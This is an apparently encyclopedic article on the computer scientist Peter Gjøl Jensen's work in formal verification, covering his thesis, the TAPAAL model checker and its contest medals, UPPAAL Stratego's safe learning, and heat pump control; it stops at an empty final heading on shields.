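# Peter Gjøl Jensen: verification tools and safe learned controllers

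## Jensen's career at Aalborg and the problems his thesis addressed

Peter Gjøl Jensen is a computer scientist at Aalborg University in Denmark. His field is formal methods, which uses mathematics to prove that a computer system behaves as intended, or to construct one that does. He builds software tools for this, mostly for systems in which timing matters, and some of the tools use machine learning. He does nearly all of this work with collaborators.

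Jensen submitted his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Analysis and Synthesis of Complex Quantitative Systems* (2018), at Aalborg in March of that year. He was an assistant professor there by October 2022, according to an interview with him in Aalborg University's *Homeowners can save a lot of money through intelligent heat pump control* (2022). He still held that post in December, when Innovation Fund Denmark gave him a grant to develop the heat pump controller further, according to Aalborg University's *Peter Gjøl Jensen receives grant to develop innovative heat pump system* (2022). He was an associate professor by September 2024, according to Andersen (2024), in *CEDAR*, and had the same title in November 2025.

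The grant led to CEDAR, a company Jensen founded in 2024 with Kenneth Yrke Jørgensen, a colleague from Aalborg, and runs as chief executive. Its control unit shifts a heat pump's running hours towards times when electricity is cheap. The unit measures the house, fits a mathematical model of how the house warms and cools, adds forecasts of weather and prices, computes a plan for the pump, and repeats the process. It computes the plan with UPPAAL Stratego, the subject of one of the papers in Jensen's thesis. In simulated houses the method cut costs by up to 30 to 40% compared with a naive controller, according to the project sheet, Annex 56's *CEDAR*. Witten (2025), in *Hot idea*, puts the saving at roughly half under ideal conditions, but describes no trial behind the figure. Jensen talks about heating in these interviews, while his published position on safe control is in technical papers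 he co-wrote.

### What a model checker does

Engineers usually look for faults by testing, which covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. Model checking automatically decides whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property. For a railway crossing, it could determine whether any sequence of events puts a train on the road while the gate is up. The answer holds for every run of the model but not for anything the model leaves out, so if the gate's motor never fails in the model, the proof doesn't cover motor failures.

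Synthesis starts from a property and constructs a controller that makes the system satisfy it. Given the trains, the gate and the requirement that the gate be down whenever a train crosses, a synthesis tool would work out when to lower the gate. Its output is a strategy, which gives the action, or the set of allowed actions, in each state. For example, a strategy might lower the gate as soon as a train passes the outer sensor.

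Two kinds of model recur in Jensen's work. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks whose values limit when it can change state. The gate could be modelled as one, with a clock that lets it go from "closing" to "down" only between eight and ten seconds after the motor starts. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move tokens between places. It suits systems in which many things happen at once. In a model of a single-track line, a train entering the track takes the only token from the place "track free", and a second train has to wait until the first puts it back.

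The number of states in a model grows rapidly as components are added, a problem called the state-space explosion. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combined states, even before clocks are added. A method that is correct in theory may therefore run out of memory on a real design.

Jensen also sorts models by what they assume about everything outside the controller. He does this by number of players, counting chance as half a player. If the controller is the only player, synthesis amounts to scheduling, and the result relies on the controller having total control of its surroundings. Adding chance gives one and a half players, as when a controller sets traffic lights for cars that arrive with known probabilities. This class includes Markov decision processes, in which a controller picks actions and chance determines the next state. The natural goal is a good result on average,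 which depends on the probabilities being accurate. With two full players, the environment may take any action the model allows, including the worst one for the controller. A cruise control that wins such a game is guaranteed to keep its distance from the car in front, provided that car behaves as the model allows.

### The thesis and the people behind it

Jensen organises the eight papers in his thesis around three obstacles to using model checking and synthesis on timed systems. The computations are too slow, tools can perform synthesis for too narrow a range of problems, and academic tools don't integrate with the ones engineers already use.

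| Subject of the paper | Jensen's co-authors | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| PTrie, a compact way to store sets of states (2017) | Larsen, Srba | Speed |
| Trace abstraction refinement for systems with clocks (2017) | Cassez, Larsen | Speed; synthesis |
| Games on timed Petri nets (2017) | Larsen, Srba | Synthesis |
| Controllers for requirements with time limits (2017) | Li, Legay, Larsen, Poulsen | Synthesis |
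| UPPAAL Stratego (2015) | David, Larsen, Mikučionis, Taankvist | Synthesis |
| Co-simulation with UPPAAL and SpaceEx (2015) | Bogomolov, Greitschus, Larsen, Mikučionis, Strump, Tripakis | Tool integration |
| Co-simulation directed by UPPAAL (2017) | Larsen, Legay, Nyman | Tool integration |
| Worst-case running time of programs (2017) | Cassez, Gonzalez | Tool integration |

Kim Guldstrand Larsen, who supervised the thesis, co-wrote seven of the eight papers. He has been a professor at Aalborg since 1993 and leads the work on UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata that won him the CAV Award, a prize in computer-aided verification, in 2013, according to Aalborg University's *Research Evaluation 2016-2020* (2021). Jiří Srba, the assistant supervisor, worked with Jensen on the Petri net papers and later on the heat pumps. Alexandre David and Marius Mikučionis helped write UPPAAL Stratego,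 which combines a guaranteed safety limit with learning, and Mikučionis also worked on the first co-simulation paper. In the preface Jensen thanks David for inspiring him to write high-performance software. Since the thesis, Jensen has also worked with Christian Schilling on shields for learned controllers, and with Srba and Stefan Schmid on verifying communication networks.

The paper on requirements with time limits illustrates what "too narrow" means. An engineer may need a system to answer every request within five seconds, as well as to avoid bad states. Metric Interval Temporal Logic can express such requirements, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether a controller that meets them exists. Jensen and his co-authors took a restricted part of the logic and turned each requirement into a monitor, an automaton that accepts a run of the system if the requirement holds.

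The monitor this translation produces is nondeterministic: it may have several possible moves for the same event. The game solver needs a deterministic monitor, so they built two, one too strict and one too lenient. A controller that satisfies the strict monitor also satisfies the real requirement. If no controller satisfies even the lenient monitor, none can satisfy the requirement. The method is inconclusive when a controller exists for the lenient monitor but not for the strict one. In the case studies, the two monitors often coincided, which made the result exact.

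### Ruling out impossible behaviour

Jensen spent six months of his doctorate in the Department of Computing at Macquarie University in Sydney, where Franck Cassez supervised him. Jensen, Cassez and Larsen adapted trace abstraction refinement, a technique for verifying ordinary programs, to systems with clocks.

Trace abstraction refinement analyzes traces, which are sequences of operations, whereas a conventional model checker explores states. It tries to show that every trace leading to an error is impossible. It starts with every such trace that the model's diagram permits, ignoring the clocks. It then picks one and checks its timing constraints with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all hold at once. If the constraints can all hold, the error is reachable and the trace demonstrates it. If they can't, the method finds a reason why, discards every trace that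 fails for the same reason, and picks another from those left. If no traces remain, the error is unreachable.

How many traces each round excludes depends on the reason used to show that a trace is impossible. Suppose a model has two clocks, *x* and *y*, which both start at zero. A loop may reset *y* to zero any number of times, and the step into the error requires *x* ≤ 2 and *y* ≥ 3. The trace that skips the loop is impossible because the two clocks are still equal. That reason excludes only this one trace, since it stops being true after the first reset. A better reason is that *y* is never greater than *x*. This holds at the start and stays true as time passes and after each reset, so it excludes the error however many times the loop runs.

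The method records this infinite family as a regular language, a pattern that a finite automaton can recognise. Here the pattern is a start, any number of passes through the loop, and then an error. The method expresses the reasoning for each operation as a Hoare triple, a statement that if one condition holds before the operation, another holds after it.

The same procedure can find safe values for constants that the designer has left unspecified. Whenever it finds a possible trace to the error, it works out which values allow that trace, removes them and continues. If it finishes, the remaining values are exactly the safe ones. It may not finish, because the problem is undecidable in general for timed systems.

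One of the test cases was Fischer's protocol, which uses delays to keep two processes from entering a critical section at once. Each process writes its name into a shared variable, waits, and enters only if its name is still there. The method automatically found which delays are safe for a fixed number of processes. These delays were the same for each number tested, which suggests that they are safe for any number, but the thesis contains no proof of that.

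In the thesis, Jensen claims only that the approach solved some problems that the leading tools of the time could not. This supports using it as an additional method but does not show that it is faster in general. Cassez, Jensen and Larsen published a journal version in 2021, which CORDIS lists among the results of the European research project *Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

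### Running UPPAAL alongside other tools

The papers on tool integration address a practical problem. Formal methods researchers tend to expect a complete description of the system in their own notation, but a company's models are spread over many programs. If the company rewrites them all for a model checker, it has to keep two versions consistent. Co-simulation avoids the rewriting by letting each tool simulate its own part of the system and exchange values with the others at set times.

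Industry has a standard for this, the Functional Mock-up Interface. It packages each part as a unit, and a "master algorithm" sets how far each unit may advance and when values pass between them. In the 2015 paper, Jensen and his co-authors packaged models from UPPAAL and from SpaceEx, a tool for systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change, and ran them under a third program, Ptolemy. This worked, but the standard required time to advance at every step, whereas timed automata often make several moves in the same instant. It also forbade circular dependencies between units, which conflicted with the way timed automata take turns. The combined simulation therefore showed only some of the behaviour that the original models allow, so it could miss faults.

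In their 2017 paper, Jensen, Larsen, Legay and Nyman replaced Ptolemy with UPPAAL. A new feature let UPPAAL call functions written in the programming language C, so a UPPAAL model could operate the other tools' units directly. The four researchers then wrote the master algorithm as a timed automaton that lets the components take turns as their original definitions require. This fixed the mismatch, at least for timed automata. Jensen says explicitly that co-simulation gives no hard guarantees. Its merit is that engineers can use it to try out existing parts quickly.

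With Cassez and Pablo Gonzalez, Jensen used the same C calls for actual model checking. They wanted to find the longest time a compiled program could take to run, which matters for systems such as airbags. They used QEMU, an existing emulator, to determine what each instruction does on an ARM processor, because modelling the whole processor in UPPAAL would have been laborious. In UPPAAL they modelled only the timing of the caches, small fast memories that can make the same instruction quick one time and slow another. UPPAAL called the emulator as it explored the program, so they didn't have to write out the program's states beforehand.

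## TAPAAL: checking Petri nets quickly, and its contest record

Jensen's thesis work on Petri nets went into TAPAAL, a model checker from Aalborg that predates his doctorate. Byg, Jørgensen and Srba presented the first release in *TAPAAL* (2009). That release had its own editor and simulator, but it translated each net into timed automata for UPPAAL to check. The team later added its own verification engine, which David, Jacobsen and colleagues describe in *TAPAAL 2.0* (2012). TAPAAL now accepts plain nets, coloured nets (whose tokens carry data), timed and stochastic nets, and games.

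### What a user can ask

In the single-track example with two trains, A and B, each train now has its own places "waiting" and "on the track", besides the shared place "track free". When a train enters the track, its own token also moves from "waiting" to "on the track", and when the train leaves, the token moves back. A marking is the number of tokens in each place. If both trains start out waiting, the net has only three reachable markings: both trains are waiting, A is on the track, or B is on the track.

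A reachability query asks whether the net can ever get into a marking of a certain kind. The obvious one here is whether both trains can be on the track at once, and they can't. Computation Tree Logic (CTL) covers questions about which options remain open along the way, such as whether A can still get onto the track from every reachable marking, which it can. Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) states what must happen in every run, such as A eventually getting onto the track. That isn't guaranteed, because B can enter and leave forever while A waits, and an engineer who checked only the CTL query would miss this.

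In a timed net, each token also has an age, and an arc from a place to a transition may accept only tokens within a certain age range.

### Storing the states

A search has to store the markings it has visited to avoid exploring them again. The usual method writes each marking as a string of bits and keeps the strings in a hash table, which is fast but stores every string in full. Many markings of a net start with the same bits, and Jensen, Larsen and Srba designed PTrie, short for "partial trie", to exploit this.

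Suppose the strings are 010001, 010110, 010111 and 111000, and that PTrie reads three bits at a time and allows two strings in a bucket. The first two strings go into one bucket unchanged, and the third overfills it. All three start with 010, so PTrie makes 010 a branch of a tree and stores only the endings 001, 110 and 111 below it. Three endings are still too many for one bucket, so PTrie splits them by their first bit, putting 001 in one bucket and 110 and 111 in another. The string 111000 doesn't start with 010, so PTrie stores all of it in a separate bucket. The buckets now hold 15 bits and the shared 010 adds three, for a total of 18, compared with 24 for the four complete strings. To look up 010111, PTrie follows the branch 010, goes to the bucket for endings that start with 1, and finds 111 there.

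The tree grows only where a bucket overflows, which is why it is called "partial". The real program reads eight bits at a time and allows 64 strings in a bucket. Each branching point takes 2,064 bytes, so PTrie does badly on long strings that differ only at the beginning and the end, because it builds a long chain of branching points for very few strings.

Jensen reports that PTrie uses 60 to 70% less memory than state-of-the-art hash maps and is about 5% slower on average. The most realistic test used 94 nets from the 2016 Model Checking Contest, each with between a million and ten billion markings, and allowed 120 GB of memory and four days. The search finished on 89 nets with PTrie and on 80 with Google's dense_hash, the faster of the two hash tables in the comparison. On those 80, PTrie was 3% slower on average and used 61% less memory.

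The saving varied a lot between nets. Some models of DNA walkers took less than 7 bytes per marking, against 36 with Google's more compact sparse_hash, while models of a production cell took more than 64 bytes, against 49 with sparse_hash. A 61% saving meant that only nine more nets could be checked, because state spaces grow so quickly that saving a constant factor raises the limit only a little.

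### Skipping redundant orders

PTrie reduces the memory needed to store each state but doesn't change the number of states. Stubborn-set reduction, a method from the computer scientist Antti Valmari, reduces that number.

Ten processes that each take one step and never affect each other have 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, since each process either has or hasn't taken its step. The steps can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all of which end in the same state, where nothing more can happen. Exploring one order, which passes through 11 states, is enough to check whether the system can reach such a deadlock.

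In a plain Petri net, a program can find these opportunities by looking at which transitions share places. At each marking it picks a set of transitions, at least one of which can fire, and it explores only the members of that set. Two rules make this safe for finding deadlocks:

- If a transition in the set can fire, every transition that competes with it for tokens must be in the set too.
- If a transition in the set can't fire because a place has too few tokens, every transition that could add tokens to that place must be in the set.

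Transitions outside the set can then wait, because they can't interfere with those inside. In the example, any single step that hasn't happened yet forms such a set.

How much the search can skip depends on the query. If the query is whether process 7 can finish before all the others, a search that always takes the steps in the order 1 to 10 never reaches that state and would wrongly return "no". For reachability, the set must therefore also contain transitions that could help reach the goal.

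The Model Checking Contest (2025) lists the techniques TAPAAL uses, including stubborn sets, state compression, simplification of both the net and the query, and trace abstraction refinement. Jensen, Cassez and Larsen adapted trace abstraction refinement to systems with clocks.

Jensen's thesis proposes this kind of reduction as a future improvement for games, where it needs more care because the smaller game must have the same winner as the full one. Suppose the controller can close a valve, the environment can open a tap, and the controller loses if both are ever open at once. The two steps use different tokens and lead to the same final state in either order. But a search that kept only the order "valve, then tap" would report a win for the controller, although the environment could win by opening the tap first. Removing the controller's moves can cause the opposite error by hiding a winning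 strategy. A cautious rule is to explore every move in states where both players can act, and to postpone moves elsewhere only if that cannot change the other player's opportunities to act.

### Games with time

Jensen, Larsen and Srba extended timed Petri nets to games, and their main example is a hard disk with three tracks. Reading a track takes 1 to 4 milliseconds, and moving the head to a neighbouring track takes 1 to 2. The environment picks the exact durations and issues read requests, with 6 to 10 milliseconds between requests in each stream. The controller decides whether to read or to move the head, and it loses if a request goes unanswered until its deadline. For a given deadline, the tool must determine whether the controller has a strategy that never loses.

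A tool can treat time as continuous or as discrete, advancing only in whole units. Discrete time is convenient because the program can visit states one at a time and store them in a PTrie. The choice doesn't affect the answer for ordinary reachability in these nets, but the three researchers proved that it can for games. A safe controller may exist in discrete time but not in continuous time, or the reverse, because fractions of a unit give both players extra moves and either player may benefit.

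Discrete and continuous time give the same answer for controllers that can only act immediately or wait for the environment's next move. The disk controller is one of these, so a search in whole milliseconds also settles whether a controller exists in continuous time, where the environment can act at any instant. The proof shows only that such a controller exists, not how to convert the discrete strategy into a continuous one. The discrete search was faster than UPPAAL Tiga, which solves games in continuous time, on certain types of system. TAPAAL added support for games in version 3.7.1, released in November 2020, according to its release notes (TAPAAL, 2021).

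### Networks, and properties of several runs

Aalborg University's *Support fo the development of the model checker TAPAAL* lists network updates as one of the tool's applications. An operator who reroutes traffic has to change many switches, which don't all change at once. During the update, packets may loop or bypass a firewall, even if the old and new routes are both correct. In a Petri game, the controller chooses which switch to update next and the environment moves a packet, so a winning strategy for the controller gives a safe order of updates. Other networks need a different model because their routers can stack any number of labels on each packet. A pushdown automaton, which is a state machine with a stack, can describe these networks. Checking whether a packet can get somewhere it shouldn't is then a pushdown reachability problem. One way to solve it faster is to search forwards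 from the start and backwards from the target, and stop as soon as the two searches meet.

Secrecy is harder to express, since no single run can show that a system leaks a password. One has to compare runs with different passwords and check that they look the same to an outsider. HyperLTL allows such comparisons by extending LTL with variables that stand for whole runs. *TAPAAL HyperLTL* (Gonzalez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first HyperLTL checker for Petri nets, which moves the chosen runs forward in step. The checker handles formulas about all combinations of runs or about the existence of one combination, but not formulas that mix the two, as in "for every run there is another run such that…", which some definitions of secrecy need.

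The experiments cover network congestion and latency, although information flow is part of the motivation. For congestion, the team ran 3,900 queries on models of 260 real network topologies, such as whether three routes between two nodes can avoid sharing a link. The obvious alternative is to copy the net once per run and check an ordinary LTL property of the copies. With two routes, the methods were about equally fast. With four, copying timed out on more than half of the queries that the new engine solved. The team also added a quick algebraic test to rule out impossible queries and compared the resulting engine with MCHyper, a HyperLTL checker that works on circuits. TAPAAL was faster on about 60% of the queries, but MCHyper solved a significant number on which TAPAAL timed out.

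### The Model Checking Contest

The Model Checking Contest has run every year since 2011 (Model Checking Contest, *Results for the MCC 2026*, 2026). It gives every tool the same models, whereas developers usually test their own tools on examples they chose themselves. The tools also run on the same computing platform (Model Checking Contest, *Call for Models*). The 2026 edition had 147 models in 1,953 variants, with 218,736 new formulas (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, 2026). Each run had 16 GB of memory and either 30 or 60 minutes.

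The contest has six categories: StateSpace (the size of the state space), GlobalProperties (general questions such as deadlock), UpperBounds (the maximum number of tokens a place can hold), Reachability, CTL and LTL. TAPAAL enters all except StateSpace. The organisers adjust the points so that a model with many variants doesn't dominate. They also multiply the points for newly submitted "surprise" models by 13, which gives these models together about half the weight of the known ones.

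A medal therefore reflects a tool's speed and coverage on this collection of nets, not whether each net matches the system it is supposed to describe. The field is also small, with six tools qualifying in 2026 and only three of them entering CTL.

TAPAAL had won a silver medal in Reachability before the 2015 contest, according to TAPAAL (2015). The table is based on the team's yearly announcements, from *Two Gold Medals and One Silver at MCC'18* (2018) to *mcc26 three gold medals* (2026), except for the 2025 silvers, which come from the contest's results page.

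| Year | Announced medals |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Gold: Reachability, CTL. Silver: UpperBounds |
| 2019 | Gold: Reachability, CTL, UpperBounds, deadlock analysis |
| 2020 | Gold: GlobalProperties, CTL. Silver: UpperBounds. Bronze: Reachability |
| 2021 | Two gold medals |
| 2022 | Gold: Reachability, CTL, LTL. Silver: UpperBounds, GlobalProperties |
| 2023 | Gold: CTL. Silver: Reachability, LTL, UpperBounds, GlobalProperties |
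| 2024 | Gold: Reachability, CTL, LTL. Silver: UpperBounds, GlobalProperties |
| 2025 | Gold: Reachability, CTL, LTL. Silver: UpperBounds, GlobalProperties |
| 2026 | Gold: Reachability, CTL, LTL |

These medals went to a team and don't show how much any one person contributed. Srba is the tool's listed representative. Jensen and Srba also co-wrote *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest* (2024) with Amat, Amparore and others. The paper analyses the contest's results from 2018 to 2023, and its co-authors include organisers and developers of rival tools.

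TAPAAL may have won a fourth gold in 2026, in UpperBounds, where the winner scored 26,892 points and the runner-up 26,883. Kordon and colleagues also gave awards for the most correct values and for the most values that no other competing tool found. They note that UpperBounds is the only category in which the awards and the scores disagree. ITS-Tools, from Sorbonne University, won both awards there, which suggests that TAPAAL won the gold. But the TAPAAL team's announcement claims only three golds.

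TAPAAL won both of these awards for the contest as a whole, with 200,985 correct values and 18,002 that no other competing tool found. Of the unique values, 13,900 were in CTL. Among its three announced golds, TAPAAL's lead was also largest in CTL, where it scored 41,208 points to the runner-up's 34,671. In LTL, it scored 53,134 to the runner-up's 50,867.

To check the tools' answers in 2025, the organisers took the values on which at least three tools agreed, and calculated each tool's "confidence" as the share of those it got right. TAPAAL reached 100% for the first time that year, according to TAPAAL's *mcc25 three gold medals* (2025), and did so again in 2026, on 182,819 values. This is good evidence that the tool is reliable, but not proof, and it can't directly cover the 18,002 values that only TAPAAL found. A tool needs a confidence of at least 99.997% to score with a value that it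 alone computed, so those values count because of TAPAAL's record on values that other tools also found.

The agreement is also less independent than it sounds. Only three competing tools entered UpperBounds in 2026, and one of them, TY, supplied 9,479 of the 28,234 values used to measure confidence in that category. If the 2025 rule still applied, the third vote on the other values must have come from a reference tool. The organisers run two of these, one built from the previous year's winners and one assembled from competitors' answers.

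Andrew Yates of the American company Ferrite Technology entered TY for the first time in 2026. Kordon and colleagues single it out because its development used generative AI. It got 44,894 of 45,041 values right, a confidence of 99.674%, which the organisers called excellent for a newcomer because past newcomers had done much worse. The 147 wrong answers left TY below the confidence threshold for scoring with values that no other tool had found.

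## UPPAAL Stratego: a hard safety limit combined with learning

A controller can obey every safety rule and still be useless, like one that keeps a car parked in the garage. Learning from simulated runs finds controllers that do well on average but may occasionally break a rule. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) presented a tool that combines safe synthesis with learning. Before that, an engineer could synthesise a safe strategy with UPPAAL Tiga, but the UPPAAL tools offered no way to check that strategy for other properties or to optimise it.

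### One model, three methods

Stratego works on a network of timed automata in which the controller chooses some moves and the environment chooses the rest. The model also assigns probabilities to the environment's moves, and prices to actions or to time spent waiting.

UPPAAL Tiga handles the safety rule. It ignores the probabilities and prices and treats the model as a two-player game against a hostile environment. Clocks can take infinitely many values, so Tiga groups these values into zones, such as "at most ten minutes have passed". For rules like "never enter a bad state" or "arrive before the deadline", it can produce the most permissive strategy, which contains every action that keeps the guarantee.

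UPPAAL Stratego then uses learning to lower the cost. It restores the probabilities and prices to the model, simulates many runs, and picks one action per state from those the permissive strategy allows. Poor training can make the learned strategy costly but not unsafe, because the forbidden actions are never available. David and colleagues call the learned strategies "near-optimal" but have no proof of how close to optimal they are.

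Statistical model checking then simulates the finished strategy many times to estimate its average cost or the probability of some event. These estimates have a margin of error, whereas Tiga's result is a proof about the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a commuter must get to work within 60 minutes. A car costs 10 and takes 20 to 50 minutes. A train costs 4 and the ride takes 30 to 50 minutes, but it comes within 10 minutes only 80% of the time. Always driving is safe, while waiting for the train however long it takes is cheaper but can make the commuter late.

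In Stratego's query language, the problem takes three lines:

```
strategy Safe = control: A<> Commuter.Work && time<=60
strategy Cheap = minE (cost) [<=200] : <> Commuter.Work under Safe
E[<=200; 500] (max: cost) under Cheap
```

The first line makes Tiga compute a strategy that gets the commuter to work by minute 60 in every possible run, and names it `Safe`. Since the environment is now hostile, the train may never come. The commuter can still wait until minute 10, because driving from then on still gets them to work by minute 60. A train boarded by minute 10 also arrives in time. `Safe` allows waiting or driving during the first 10 minutes. If no train has come by minute 10, it allows only driving.

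The second line learns the strategy with the lowest expected cost. The words `under Safe` restrict it to the actions that `Safe` allows, and `[<=200]` limits each simulated run to 200 minutes. The best strategy is to wait the full 10 minutes and then drive if necessary, with an expected cost of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. Without `under Safe`, learning would favour waiting indefinitely, at a cost of 4, which is 1.2 less per trip.

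The third line estimates the average cost from 500 simulated trips. The estimate would usually be within about 0.2 of the true 5.2.

Safety depends on the limits in the model, and the probabilities affect only the cost. If the model is wrong about the train and it comes in time on only half the days, the average cost rises to 7, but the commuter is never late. If the car can really take 55 minutes, a commuter who leaves at minute 10 may arrive at minute 65, so the guarantee no longer holds.

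The UPPAAL website has a similar example with simulation results. A traveller, again with a deadline of 60 minutes, chooses between a bicycle, a car and a train. The bicycle takes 42 to 45 minutes. The car usually takes 20 minutes but can take up to 140 in heavy traffic, and the train is sometimes cancelled.

| Strategy | Average trip | Arrival within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28 minutes | About 97% (estimate) |
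| Safe | 33 minutes | Always (proof) |
| Fast, with no safety limit | 15.4 minutes | About 94% (estimate) |
| Fast, under the safe strategy | 22.4 minutes | Over 99% (estimate) |

The safe strategy is slow partly because it allows several actions and the simulation picks among them at random. Learning replaces those random picks with good ones, usually the train, with the bicycle as a fallback.

The last estimate is weaker than the guarantee. UPPAAL's exact checker can't examine the learned strategies because it only handles strategies expressed entirely in zones. The fast, safe strategy is proven to meet the deadline because Stratego builds it using only actions that the safe strategy allows. No late arrivals occurred in the simulations.

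Named strategies also let an engineer run several queries in a row. In the 2015 paper's example, four people share a newspaper, and each section can have only one reader at a time. The first query finds a strategy that lets Kim finish within an hour, in time for his plane. The second checks whether this strategy also guarantees that Marius finishes in time, and it doesn't. The third improves Peter's chances while still getting Kim to his plane on time, and the fourth estimates that Jakob finishes under this new strategy with probability at least 0.9.

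### Learning when states are continuous

A learner can't keep a separate cost estimate for every state if the states include times, speeds or temperatures. *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by dividing the states into regions and making the regions finer where it matters.

They define the problem as a Euclidean Markov decision process. Its main parts are:

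- *S*, the set of states, a closed and bounded set of points in K-dimensional space. Each point is a list of K numbers, such as a time and a temperature.
- *A*, a finite set of actions.
- *T*, the transition density. The probability that action *a* in state *s* leads into some region is the integral of *T*(*s*, *a*)(*t*) over the states *t* in that region.

There is also a starting state, a set of goal states, and a cost *C*(*s*, *a*, *t*) for each step. If a strategy σ picks action *a* in state *s* with probability σ(*s*)(*a*), its expected cost *E* is zero at the goal and elsewhere satisfies

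*E*(*s*) = Σₐ σ(*s*)(*a*) · ∫ *T*(*s*, *a*)(*t*) · [*C*(*s*, *a*, *t*) + *E*(*t*)] d*t*

This is the cost of the next step plus the expected cost of all later steps, averaged over the possible actions and next states. One usually can't write down an exact solution to the equation.

In one small example, a number *x* lies between 0 and 10, and the goal is to get it above 9. In each round, the controller either resets *x* to 0 at no cost or keeps it at a cost of 15. Then *x* jumps to a random value between its current value and 10, at a cost of 2 per unit of increase. Keeping *x* makes sense when it is already high. Choosing at random costs 81.73 on average, and keeping *x* only above 7 costs 51.91. The learning method found a strategy that keeps *x* above 4.8 and costs 48.16. If the controller keeps *x* only above *c*, and *z* = 10 − *c*, the expected cost is 100/*z* + 15 ln *z* + *z* − 1.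 The minimum is 48.14, at *c* = 5, which is very close to the cost of the learned strategy.

The method is a form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the expected cost of each action in each state. Here, it estimates these costs for regions instead of individual states. The whole space starts as one region. The program simulates a run to the goal and then goes through it backwards. At each step, it moves the estimate for the chosen action closer to the cost of that step plus the lowest estimate for the next state. It also keeps statistics on possible cuts through each region, one per dimension. If the costs on the two sides of a cut keep differing, it splits the region there. A second version, M-learning, first estimates the probabilities and costs of moving between regions and calculates the expected costs from those.

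Jaeger and colleagues compared both versions with Stratego's older learning algorithms, repeating each experiment 50 times. With 10,000 training runs, one of the new versions had the lowest median cost on eight of the nine models in their published table. On one floor-heating model, the medians were 267 for M-learning, 278 for Q-learning and 310 for the best older algorithm. With 100 runs, the older algorithm did better on that model. It also had the lowest median at 10,000 runs on a motorway model with three other cars, at 6 against 8 and 14 for the new versions. Their claim of better convergence is therefore fair as a general tendency. They did not prove that learning converges while the regions are still changing, or address the safety of the learned strategies.

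Learning a strategy also doesn't show how far it is from the best one. *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues, 2020), which Jensen also co-authored, shows how to calculate bounds on the best possible cost. The method treats each region as a single state. Because probabilities and costs vary within a region, it keeps the whole range of values, which makes the process "imprecise". Assuming the most favourable values gives a lower bound on the cost, and assuming the worst gives an upper bound.

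The bounds can be wide, ranging from 23.6 to 152 with three regions in the example with *x*. But the 2020 paper proves that the true optimum lies between them and that splitting regions never makes them worse. If the model's probabilities and costs vary continuously and the number of steps is limited, the bounds come arbitrarily close together as the regions shrink. For runs of unlimited length, this is a conjecture in the paper.

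The team then used the bounds to check what Stratego had learned about a walker who must cross a line in time, moving either slowly at low cost or fast at high cost. Some of the learned costs fell outside the bounds, so they were certainly wrong. The learned actions differed most from the calculated ones in situations that a walker rarely reaches from the usual starting point, where Stratego had little data. This does little harm if the controller always starts from that point, but it could matter if it starts elsewhere. Calculating the bounds requires a full model, whereas learning needs only a simulator.

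### Applications and the limit of exact solving

Jensen co-wrote the COVID-19 and heating studies below, but not the ones on industrial drives and cruise control. Only the cruise control study combines a Tiga guarantee with learning.

*Fluid Model-Checking in UPPAAL for Covid-19* (2020), by Jensen, Jørgensen and colleagues, used simulation and estimation but no synthesis. The team wanted to follow individual people through an epidemic, but one simulation of 10,000 individuals took 407 seconds. Modelling 30 people individually and the other 9,970 with differential equations cut the time to 0.16 seconds. In another model, of a family in Copenhagen, the father had an estimated 74% chance of exposure within 300 days. His son, who had no leisure activities outside the home, had a 73% chance when living with his parents and 66% when living alone, each with a margin of 2.5 percentage points. These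 estimates depend on the infection rates the team assumed for each place. A follow-up by Bilgram, Jensen and colleagues, *An investigation of safe and near-optimal strategies for prevention of Covid-19 exposure*, moved from prediction to synthesising strategies.

*Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building* (Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) applies Stratego's learning to six occupied apartments in northern Denmark that share a heat pump and a 200-litre hot-water tank. Like CEDAR's control unit, the controller combines weather forecasts and electricity prices with a fitted heat model. Each apartment has its own model. The controller cut energy costs by 43% compared with the building's existing weather-based control, while keeping the apartments comfortable. It weighs comfort against cost rather than treating comfort as a hard limit.

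The 43% seems to come from simulation, not from running the controller in the building, since the study used recorded data and a fitted model. The model's average error was about 0.3°C on the same three weeks of data that the team used to fit it, and it missed nearly half of the temperature peaks. The team recommends refitting the model about every six weeks.

Hasrat, Kang and Graulund (2025), in *Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems*, modelled a motor drive from the Danish company Danfoss. They first checked 12 properties exactly, including that the motor stops after the diagnostics detect a fault. They then used Q-learning to raise the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are harmless or detected, to the required 90%. In the model, a value of 0 or 1 determines whether the diagnostics miss or catch a fault, and Stratego selects those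 values during learning. The result therefore shows that catching more faults would meet the target, but not how to build diagnostics that catch them. The work did not involve a physical drive.

The cruise control, by Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist, dates from 2015 and ran only in simulation. Each second, the controlled car chooses its acceleration, and then the car in front chooses its own. The distance between them must stay above 5. According to UPPAAL, a car that chose at random broke this rule within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs. Tiga found a strategy that never breaks it but could let the car fall far behind. Learning within the safe strategy reduced the average distance from 138 to 24.

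The real motion of the cars follows differential equations, which Tiga's zones can't handle. Zones work for clocks, which all advance at the same rate, but not for a distance that changes with speed. The three researchers therefore gave Tiga a simplified version of the game that updates distance and speed in whole numbers once a second. These values match the continuous ones at each whole second, but the cars could in principle come closer in between. The evidence on this point is ten simulated runs in which the continuous distance stayed above 5.

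No algorithm can decide in every case whether a safe strategy exists for a system with general continuous motion. To get Tiga's guarantee, an engineer has to find a simplified model that Tiga can solve, and then show separately that the model covers everything the continuous system can do.

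## Shields for learned controllers: method, experiments and limits

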